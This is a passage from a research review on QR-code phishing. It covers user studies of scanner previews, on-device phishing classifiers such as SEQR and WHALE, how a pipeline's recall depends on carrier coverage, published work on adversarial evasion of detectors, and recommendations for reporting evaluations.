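Payment prompts depend on the app. UBS's *Your bank will never ask you to scan a QR code* warns that apps often process payment codes automatically, and that criminals tape their own codes over genuine ones. American Banker's *The promise and perils of QR codes in banking* reports a World Bank recommendation that payment apps display the merchant's name and a digital signature. The name would help a customer notice that a café's code pays somebody else, and the signature could stop a criminal from copying the café's name.

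### How often people use the preview

The best evidence from a public place comes from Sharevski, Mossano and colleagues, in *Exploring Phishing Threats through QR Codes in Naturalistic Settings*. In early 2023 they put up posters in busy parts of a US city, inviting people to scan a QR code to help Ukrainians. They waited nearby and interviewed everyone who scanned one. All 42 participants used their phone's standard scanner.

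The posters had three versions of the link. The first had a plausible domain, the second used a link shortener, and the third had a domain containing the word "phish".

| Link | People who scanned it | People who gave up after the preview |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible domain | 11 | 1 |
| Shortened | 15 | 1 |
| Domain containing "phish" | 16 | 7 |

Of the 26 people who saw a plausible or shortened link, two (8%) gave up, compared with 44% of those who saw a link containing "phish". One of the two had simply changed their mind. The plausible domain gave people little reason to stop, so opening it does not show that they ignored a warning sign. The "phish" link is better evidence of that, because nine of the 16 people who saw it opened it despite the obvious clue.

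These groups are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 1% to 25% for the first two links combined and from about 20% to 70% for the third. If the wording of the link made no difference, a gap at least this unlikely would occur about 1.6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The study is reasonable evidence that some people react to an obvious clue, but it cannot give a precise rate. It also cannot show whether shortened links make people more or less cautious than plausible ones, because one person gave up in each of those two groups.

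Of the 42 participants, 28 (67%) said they had opened the link without inspecting it. Seven or eight blamed the scanner (the paper's counts differ). One said the address disappeared before they could investigate it. The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not look at their phones. The poster's cause also appealed to many participants, so people may behave differently when they scan a menu or pay for parking.

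A smaller study, *QR Code Integrity by Design* (Bekavac, Mayer and Strecker, 2024), examined codes that someone had replaced. It compared posters with ordinary codes to designs that make tampering easier to see. According to Mossano and colleagues' review, the ordinary codes raised no suspicion, and 13 of the 27 participants did not check the address before visiting it.

### Fraudulent payments in readable form

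Kowalewski, Lassak and colleagues (2025), in *Scanned and Scammed*, ran three experiments with 1,876 participants in total. The experiments simulated everyday tasks, such as shopping and paying online, and compared how people reacted to traditional attacks and QR code attacks.

In the payment experiment, an email asked for a donation. Some participants received the bank details as text to enter by hand, while others received them in a QR code. Of those who received the QR code, 13% recognised the request as fraudulent, compared with 46% of those who had to enter the details.

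Mossano and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, 87% of people went ahead with the payment when shown a QR code and 54% when shown text. In each case, this share and the share reported as recognising the fraud add up to 100%, so the study apparently counted everyone who did not pay as having recognised it. Some of them may have had another reason not to donate.

Readability is also not the only difference in this comparison. Typing an account number takes time and makes people look at it, whereas a preview needs only a glance and a tap, so a clearer preview might achieve less than the 33-point difference suggests. More than half of the participants paid even with the details in front of them.

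In the shopping experiment, 53.2% of participants visited the address in a malicious QR code from an email. Only a third of participants had heard of QR phishing, which may explain some of the results, although people who know about an attack can still miss it.

### SEQR: a preview with more guidance

Mossano and colleagues built SEQR (Security Enhanced QR code scanner), an Android app, to help people judge what they scan. It first looks up the decoded web address in PhishTank and shows a red warning if there is a match. Otherwise, it checks whether the registrable domain is among the 100 most popular in a public ranking of websites. If so, SEQR shows a green outline and a "low risk" label. If not, it shows a grey outline and a request to check the domain, and for three seconds it disables the button that opens the page.

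SEQR shows only the registrable domain, with extra space between the letters to make misspellings easier to notice. If the code contains a short link from a service that SEQR recognises, the app shows the destination's domain instead. It finds the destination at the moment of scanning, so it can detect a change that the link's owner made after an email filter checked the link. SEQR's lookups reduce privacy somewhat, because they reveal the scan to the shortening service and the addresses being checked to PhishTank.

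In the first experiment, 556 people in the United States, 139 in each group, used one of four simulated scanners in an online survey. Everyone scanned 12 codes, half of them phishing, and chose whether to open each address or cancel. One group used SEQR after a short tutorial on the app and on common tricks in web addresses, and another used it without the tutorial.

| Scanner | Phishing codes refused | Legitimate codes opened | All answers correct |
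|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 55.5% | 74.7% | 65.1% |
| iPhone | 68.9% | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| SEQR without tutorial | 83.9% | 81.5% | 82.7% |
| SEQR with tutorial | 94.2% | 92.5% | 93.4% |

The differences between the rows suggest what helps. The iPhone group's refusal rate for phishing codes was 13 percentage points higher than the Samsung group's, probably in part because the iPhone's preview left out most of the distracting text. The rate with SEQR, without the tutorial, was 15 points higher than the iPhone group's. SEQR displays the domain in a similar way to the iPhone, so Mossano and colleagues attribute the difference to SEQR's risk labels. Adding the tutorial raised the rate by another 10 points.

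The clearest example was an address that began with a news channel's name but belonged to another domain. Only 19% of the Samsung group refused it, compared with 42% of the iPhone group and 94% of those who used SEQR with the tutorial.

The test codes made the labels unusually informative. Three of the six legitimate codes had a green label, but none of the phishing codes did, so a participant could have refused all the phishing by opening only green codes, without reading any domains. Most people who had completed the tutorial did better than that, since they opened 86% of the legitimate codes with a grey label. People without the tutorial opened only 66% of these codes, while the iPhone group opened 74% for the same addresses, so the unexplained warning evidently put some people off legitimate sites.

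A second experiment, with the same codes and 417 new participants, compared an improved version, SEQR 2.0, with the open-source scanner it was based on. People who used SEQR 2.0 with its tutorial refused 95% of the phishing codes, compared with 74% for people who used the open-source scanner. This is similar to the result of the first experiment, which makes it unlikely that the first result was due to chance.

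Both experiments probably overstate how well people would do in daily life. Participants knew that their task was to find phishing, half of the codes were malicious, and all the codes involved well-known organisations. Someone paying for parking is unlikely to be looking for phishing and may not know the operator's real domain. Frequent warnings could also teach people to ignore them. In feedback on the first version, participants complained 28 times about the number of "unknown risk" warnings. SEQR 2.0 therefore treats a domain as low risk once the user has opened two addresses on it. This reduces the warnings but relies on the user having judged those addresses correctly.

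SEQR gives guidance for only two types of payload. For a phone number, it warns about possible high charges and waits for the user to press a button before calling. It displays everything else as plain text, including Wi-Fi settings, contact cards and app links with custom schemes. This prevents immediate action but doesn't explain what the payload would do. The team says the app needs to handle the most common of these formats before release.

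Sign-in links that look like web addresses still open the relevant app if the user agrees. SEQR could give a malicious device-linking code a green label if the app's domain is popular enough. It could do the same for a phishing page that PhishTank has not listed if the page is on a popular document-sharing service. The team assumes that such services police their users' content, but attackers often use them anyway.

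### QsecR and WHALE: classifiers inside the scanner

Other scanners leave more of the decision to software. *QsecR* (Rafsanjani, Kamaruddin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, an Android app that handles web addresses. It decodes the QR code, checks for redirects and known malicious addresses, and combines features of the address, its host and the page into a risk score. Mossano and colleagues note that the app doesn't explain how to interpret the score, and that nobody evaluated it with users.

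QsecR examines a page as it first loads, so it may miss changes that happen after the visitor does something. *WebView-Based Hybrid Analysis of Link and Event for On-Device QR Phishing Detection* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes WHALE, a scanner designed to check for these changes. It opens the address in an isolated browser window inside the app, with no access to the user's cookies, saved passwords or existing logins.

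WHALE first uses a small model to score the address and page on 54 features. It blocks addresses with high scores and opens those with low scores for the user. If the score is in between and the page asks for credentials, WHALE submits a false username and password and compares the page before and after. A second model uses 59 features of this comparison, such as whether the form changes or asks for something new.

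| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Average time on a Galaxy S23 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, on the initial page | 93.9% | 93.1% | 94.8% | 0.06 seconds |
| Second, after the false login | 91.5% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 4.2 seconds |

Going by the published figures, the first model wrongly flags about 7% of legitimate pages and the second about 12%. As Harb and colleagues point out, Woo and colleagues tested the two stages separately, so these scores don't show how often the complete system would be right.

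WHALE handles only web addresses, and its second stage works only on pages where it can submit the false credentials. Woo and colleagues excluded pages behind a CAPTCHA or multi-factor authentication from that stage's main evaluation, along with scams that don't ask for credentials. These exclusions are important because many of the campaigns Microsoft observed in 2026 used CAPTCHAs, and a device-linking attack needs no password.

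WHALE runs its analysis on the phone but still contacts the attacker's server. *ALFA* argues that opening addresses in a phone's embedded browser can be dangerous, and cites research on how attackers evade sandboxes. The isolated window protects the user's stored data from the page, but it might not contain an attack on the browser software. Using a real phone may help, however, because a server that shows its phishing page only to phones is less likely to hide it from WHALE.

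### Better previews or another classifier?

Evidence that people ignore previews can support either automatic detection or clearer previews. Harb and colleagues cite Kowalewski and colleagues' results as a reason to develop automatic detection. Sharevski and colleagues proposed clearer previews and rejected a regularly updated blocklist in the scanner, because it would slow scanning, raise privacy concerns and duplicate a check that browsers already make. Four of those five researchers later worked on SEQR, which consults an online database, so they evidently came to accept some of these drawbacks.

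A preview can protect people only if they read it and then make the right decision. The share of attacks it stops is therefore the share of people who read it multiplied by the share of those readers who recognise an attack. In the poster study, nine of 42 people (21%) said they had inspected the address in the scanner. If 21% of people read the preview and everyone else goes ahead, the preview would stop about 15% of attacks at the iPhone group's detection rate of 69%, and about 20% at SEQR's rate of 94%.

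This estimate combines two very different studies, so the exact percentages mean little. But it shows that a clearer display has a limited effect if few people look at it. If half of all users read the iPhone's preview, it would stop about 34% of attacks, more than SEQR would stop if 21% read its display. SEQR's three-second delay might lead more people to read the display, but the experiments couldn't measure this because all the participants already had a reason to look.

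The share of attacks a classifier stops is its coverage multiplied by its recall, regardless of whether the user is paying attention. With 95% recall, it would need to cover only about 21% of attacks to match the 20% in this example. For web addresses, automatically blocking known or highly suspicious sites is therefore likely to protect more people than a better preview alone. Users would also have fewer decisions to make, which might help them take the remaining warnings seriously.

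The case for previews is stronger where classifiers have little to analyse. A user may know that they never asked to link a device, or that the café's payment should not go to a stranger, but a model can't determine this from the code alone. For these payloads, a prompt should state the consequence, such as giving another device access to the user's messages, and ask for deliberate confirmation. SEQR's experiments tested only web addresses, so its 94% result is not evidence that people would understand or obey such a prompt.

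## What accuracy on a fixed input says about the whole pipeline

Researchers usually test a phishing classifier on one kind of input, such as a list of web addresses. A recall of 98% on that list does not mean that an email filter containing the classifier stops 98% of phishing emails. The argument has three premises:

1. The attacker chooses the carrier.
2. A classifier's measured accuracy applies only to inputs that it receives.
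3. No extractor reads every carrier.

Therefore, the measured accuracy does not show what share of attacks the whole pipeline stops.

Attackers can change carriers easily. WeLiveSecurity notes that a QR code takes seconds to make and that many phishing kits include a generator. The main limit is that the victim must be able to open the carrier.

Every item in a URL test set is already a URL, so the measured accuracy applies only to URLs. Even then, the result holds in practice only if real URLs resemble those in the test. URLTran's recall, for example, was 98% on a benchmark but 80% on social-media links.

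No current extractor reads every carrier. ESET, for example, says its scanner finds QR codes in "the vast majority of file types". This limitation could become less important as extractors improve, but an email filter can't read a sticker on a parking machine, or a protected file without the password.

A classifier's recall can differ from the whole pipeline's because some attacks arrive in carriers the classifier doesn't read. The gap can grow if attackers choose those carriers more often. This doesn't show that the pipeline is weak, since other checks may catch attacks that the classifier never receives.

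### Calculating a pipeline's recall

Let c be coverage, r the classifier's recall on the inputs it receives, and o the recall of the other checks on the remaining attacks. Then

pipeline recall = c × r + (1 − c) × o.

Suppose the classifier's recall is 98% and the extractor can't read QR codes, which ESET finds in 11% of the phishing emails it detects. If those emails contain nothing else for the classifier to score, coverage is 89%. If no other check catches them, the pipeline's recall is 0.89 × 0.98, or about 87%.

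Out of 1,000 phishing emails, the classifier would miss about 18 of the 890 it received, and another 110 would never reach it. A perfect classifier would raise the pipeline's recall only to 89%. A decoder that read 90% of the QR codes would raise it to 97%, with no change to the classifier.

Other checks, such as those on the sender or the wording, also make a large difference:

| Share of QR emails that other checks catch | Pipeline recall | Missed per 1,000 phishing emails |
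|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 128 |
| 25% | 90% | 100 |
| 50% | 93% | 73 |
| 75% | 95% | 45 |
| 98% | 98% | 20 |

The result depends heavily on whose mail the filter scans. Microsoft's monthly figures add up to about 36.5 million QR attacks in the second quarter of 2026, or 0.5% of the phishing emails it detected. At that share, the same blind spot would lower recall only from 98% to 97.5%.

The formula also leaves out any attacks that the classifier receives and misses but another check catches, so the true recall could be somewhat higher.

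The mix of attacks can change too. If the share of attacks that use QR codes rose from 11% to 30% and no other check caught them, the pipeline's recall would fall to 69%, even with the same classifier and extractor. Total recall is the sum of w × R over all attack types, where w is a type's share of attacks and R is the pipeline's recall on that type. An attacker who knows which type has the lowest R can send only that type, so against such an attacker the lowest R matters more than total recall.

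### Changing features and changing real objects

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers make models fail. Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies them. A common way to find such an alteration is to use the model's gradient, which shows how a small change in each input value would affect the output.

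Altering an input to fool a model is fairly simple for images, because changing a few pixels produces another image. It is harder for a phishing email or an app, because the model receives only features computed from the real object. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish changes to the features ("feature space") from changes to the real object ("problem space").

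Let z be the real object, φ(z) its features and g the classifier. In feature space, the attacker looks for a change δ to the features such that

g(φ(z) + δ) = harmless.

In problem space, the attacker needs a change T to the object itself such that

g(φ(T(z))) = harmless.

A solution in feature space may be useless in practice because φ usually can't be inverted. A program can easily compute an address's length, entropy and share of digits, but a list of desired values isn't enough to find an address that has them, and there may be none. Changing the object to adjust one feature can also alter others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

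They also set out four constraints on a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its harmful function, it must look plausible to a person, and the change must survive preprocessing such as image compression. In an experiment with 170,000 Android apps, they produced malicious apps that met these constraints and evaded a classifier, even after its designers had hardened it. Producing each app took a few minutes on average.

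An attacker who moves a web address into a QR code also changes the real object. But if the extractor can't read the code, φ(T(z)) doesn't exist and g never runs, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about g. In an extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) examine adversarial training, which adds altered examples to a model's training data. This can make g harder to fool, but it has no effect on an email that g never receives.

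### Where an attacker can intervene

Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, divide a phishing-page detector into four "spaces" where an attacker could make a change:

| Space | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The page or its address | Only their own site |
| Preprocessing | The features as the detector computes them | Write access inside the detector |
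| Machine learning | The finished features, just before the model uses them | Write access deeper inside the detector |
| Output | The verdict | Control of the detector's output |

For example, an attacker with access to preprocessing could make the detector record a 40-character address as 20 characters long. An attacker with access to the machine-learning space could set the length to zero, a length no real address has.

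This partly answers Pierazzi and colleagues' criticism of feature-space experiments. An attacker who can alter data inside the detector could realistically make changes that are impossible on a real page. However, that access is hard to get, and most phishing attempts fail anyway, so a typical phisher has little reason to seek it.

*SpacePhish* tested 18 detectors against 12 attacks and repeated the experiment 50 times. Easy changes to the website typically reduced detection by 3–10%. One simple model's recall fell from 86% to 36%, while another model showed no significant change. In some tests, recall rose because the simulated attacker guessed wrong and made the pages look more like phishing.

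Changing the carrier belongs in the category of attacks that take the least effort, because the attacker alters only their own message. It can still have a larger effect than tampering with the features, since it may prevent the detector from computing any. *SpacePhish* did not measure this effect, because every page in its experiments entered the detector.

### What real phishers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial detector that judges phishing pages by their appearance. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages that imitated commonly targeted sites. Two researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them until they found 100 that could have been adversarial examples.

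All 100 pages had simple alterations, such as a blurred, cropped or missing logo. The team concluded that attackers probably had not used gradients, but could not rule it out from the pages alone.

The sample is also limited to pages that made the detector uncertain, so it leaves out any page that the detector confidently passed. The most successful attacks may therefore be missing, including any optimised ones. The records also leave out attacks that never led to a web page.

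The same team reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% ran experiments on real systems, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One of the papers that tested real systems described an attack on image recognition in which preprocessing changed what the picture showed. The system failed because the model correctly labelled the altered picture instead of the original.

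### What newer research adds

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. It relies on earlier work for this claim, so it isn't independent confirmation.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages. All seven did worse than in their original papers. The team manually analysed 6,000 failures and found that many pages used simple tricks, such as removing or recolouring a logo. Others exploited the pipeline, for example by leaving out the login form that a later stage was designed to find.

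Simple tricks are also common in the emails themselves. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* tested whether ten ways of disguising an email's body were associated with a spam filter's score. Emails that put their message in a picture tended to get less suspicious scores, while those with malformed HTML tended to get more suspicious ones. A disguise can therefore work against the attacker, although the study covered only one filter configuration and 386 emails.

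The main evidence that optimised attacks can also be practical is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify a file's type, then sends the file to a scanner for that type. The researchers, most of them at Google, could mislead Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. Malware could then go to the wrong scanner, and the team confirmed with Gmail's staff that some of it could get past the entire pipeline.

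The right scanner never received the file, so its accuracy made no difference. Coverage should therefore count only items that reach a suitable check, not everything the extractor opens. Google has since deployed a defence, and even a well-resourced attacker would now have to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

This demonstration used malware and did not target real users. It shows that a gradient-based attack can sometimes be easier than hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner. For phishing, changing the carrier is usually easier than a gradient-based attack.

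### Can a filter convert everything to a readable form?

One objection to the argument is that a filter can normalise all content (convert it to a standard form) before scoring it, by rendering the email, opening the attachments and decoding the QR codes. An attack that relies on an unusual encoding then has to survive the conversion, which is one of Pierazzi and colleagues' constraints.

Normalisation works well when an ordinary phishing address is hidden in an altered QR code or a less common file type, because the disguise doesn't help the attacker once the filter has recovered the address. In the earlier example, a decoder that read 90% of codes removed most of the gap.

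The classifier may still catch fewer than 98% of the phishing addresses that the conversion recovers, because its 98% recall is an average over test addresses and the recovered ones may be harder to classify. The conversion can also go wrong, as Magika's errors show.

A URL classifier can't score Wi-Fi settings, a phone number or a payment request, even after a decoder has successfully turned them into text. It also can't detect a malicious authorisation from the address if that address belongs to the genuine service.

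### Do unusual carriers cost attackers victims?

Scanning a QR code takes more effort than clicking a link, so some recipients may not bother. Losing these victims could outweigh the advantage of evading the filter. If d is the share of emails that get through and v is the share of their recipients who fall for the attack, the number of victims per email sent is d × v.

Suppose a filter stops 98% of ordinary phishing links but no QR codes. The fraction that gets through, d, is then 0.02 for links and 1 for QR codes. QR phishing would produce fewer victims per email sent only if people were less than 1/50 as likely to fall for a QR code as for a link. If other checks stopped half the QR emails, the threshold would be 1/25.

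There is no sign of a difference that large. If anything, the payment experiment that Harb and colleagues cite suggests that QR codes can make people less cautious, although it compared scanning a code with typing in bank details, not with clicking a link.

The objection is stronger for a malicious Wi-Fi code, because the attacker also needs equipment near the victim. That may help explain why there appear to be no documented cases. Callback phishing takes extra work too, because somebody has to answer the phone. Attackers evidently still find it worthwhile, since 13.6% of the emails that Park and colleagues studied asked for offline contact.

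### Can a detector catch the attack at the web page?

Park and colleagues found that attackers vary their stories much more than what they ask victims to do. No theme appeared in more than 21.3% of emails, but 73.0% asked the recipient only to open a link. A check in the browser or on the company's network could therefore stop many attacks, whether the address came from a message, a PDF or a QR code.

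This is a good answer for carriers that hide ordinary web addresses, but it doesn't cover all phishing. Even if every email that asked for several actions included a link, links would appear in only about 77% of requests. Most of the other emails ask for something that needn't involve a web page, such as a phone call.

Page detectors also miss many phishing pages. In Ji and colleagues' test, Phishpedia caught 70% of all the phishing pages after the team updated Phishpedia's list of logos. If it covered 77% of attacks and caught 70% of those, it would stop about 54% of all attacks. The 54% figure is only an illustration, because the two datasets come from different years and a commercial system may combine several better checks.

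CAPTCHAs are a smaller problem by volume. Microsoft's monthly figures for phishing behind a CAPTCHA add up to about 13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2026, less than 0.2% of the phishing emails it detected. But Microsoft can count only the attacks it recognises, and attackers could use CAPTCHAs more often if other pages became easier to block.

A page check also fails when the last page is genuine, as in device code phishing, unless it catches a malicious page earlier in the attack.

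### Can sender and behaviour checks fill the gap?

Checks on the sender and on patterns of activity don't depend on the carrier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a system at Facebook that runs such checks before it examines content. The first of its four layers looks for automated activity, the second for fake or compromised accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. The last is a classifier that judges the content itself. An attacker has to get past all four and often can't tell which one caught the attack.

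These checks are most useful when a message contains no payload, because a better extractor would find nothing in it. In business email compromise, for example, a criminal poses as a colleague or business contact, often to obtain money. Microsoft found that 87–92% of the first messages in these attacks were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?"

The messages in the campaign of 1 June 2026 passed SPF and DKIM, so those sender checks did not reveal the fraud. However, an automated system sent them in bulk, and some used an executive's name with an unrelated domain. A filter could have looked for that combination.

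Behaviour checks work less well against a single email to a carefully chosen person, because there is no campaign to notice. They also work less well against compromised accounts, which have genuine histories, and against invitations sent through legitimate services. A QR code on a poster has no email sender to check. For attacks that arrive by email, behaviour checks can detect the attack whatever its payload, if the sender's behaviour is unusual enough.

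In the worked example, other checks would have to catch about 71% of the QR emails to bring the pipeline's recall up to 95%. A company that relies on such checks should measure their recall on QR emails, because their recall on ordinary phishing may not apply. QR emails often contain less text and may come from different senders.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should start with complete messages and give separate results for each combination of carrier and payload. The invented results below show what a single overall score can hide:

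| Attack | Emails | Reached the classifier | Stopped by the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address in message text | 800 | 800 | 784 |
| Web address in a QR code | 110 | 88 | 90 |
| Phone number in a PDF | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Wi-Fi settings in a QR code | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 888 | 914 |

If the classifier flagged 870 of the 888 emails it received, its recall would be 98%. Coverage would be 89% and the pipeline's recall would be 91%. The system missed every attack with Wi-Fi settings, but a reader could not tell that from any of these figures.

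With separate results for each type, an organisation can also calculate recall for its own mail by weighting each type's recall by that type's share of the attacks it receives. It then doesn't have to choose between ESET's 11% and Microsoft's 0.5%.

Each type needs enough examples. If a system catches all 30 examples of one type, its true miss rate on that type could still be as high as about 10% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 300 examples and no misses, the limit falls to about 1%.

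The evaluation should also test types that were absent from training. Ji and colleagues did this with brands. They gave results for brands that the detectors knew and for all brands together, and the difference between their totals gives the recall on unfamiliar brands:

| Detector | Known brands | All brands | Unfamiliar brands (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 88% | 70% | 31% |
| Involution | 85% | 67% | 26% |
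| PhishIntention | 66% | 53% | 22% |

Even the result for all brands considerably understates the detectors' weakness, because most of the pages imitated brands they knew. The detectors may also have caught some of the pages in the last column by luck, by matching the logo to the wrong brand.

Researchers could run a similar test on payloads by leaving one type out of training and then testing on it. Trad and Chehab initially expected their QR classifier to work on other payloads but tested only web addresses. *CIC-Trap4Phish* improves on this by reporting separate results for several file types, but it trains and tests a different model on each one, so it doesn't show how a model handles a type missing from its training data.

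Every recall figure should be reported with the false alarm rate. In Ji and colleagues' test on all brands with the original reference list, another detector, PhishZoo, caught 78% of phishing pages, while the next best caught 64%. But PhishZoo also flagged 94% of legitimate pages, which would make it useless in practice.

Finally, an evaluation should include how much content the system couldn't read and how the system handled that content. Nasr and colleagues quote such a figure from Google, which used Magika to reduce the share of files it couldn't identify to 3%. A complete report would also include how many of those files were malicious and whether the system blocked them, delivered them with a warning or delivered them without one.

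Leaving unreadable items out of the test makes the results harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues' crawler could open only 39% of the 15.7 million phishing addresses it received. Most of the failures came from server shutdowns and network errors. Excluding pages that no longer existed was reasonable, since victims could not have opened them either. But if a page blocks the crawler and still opens for victims, an evaluation should count it as a missed attack unless another check stops it.
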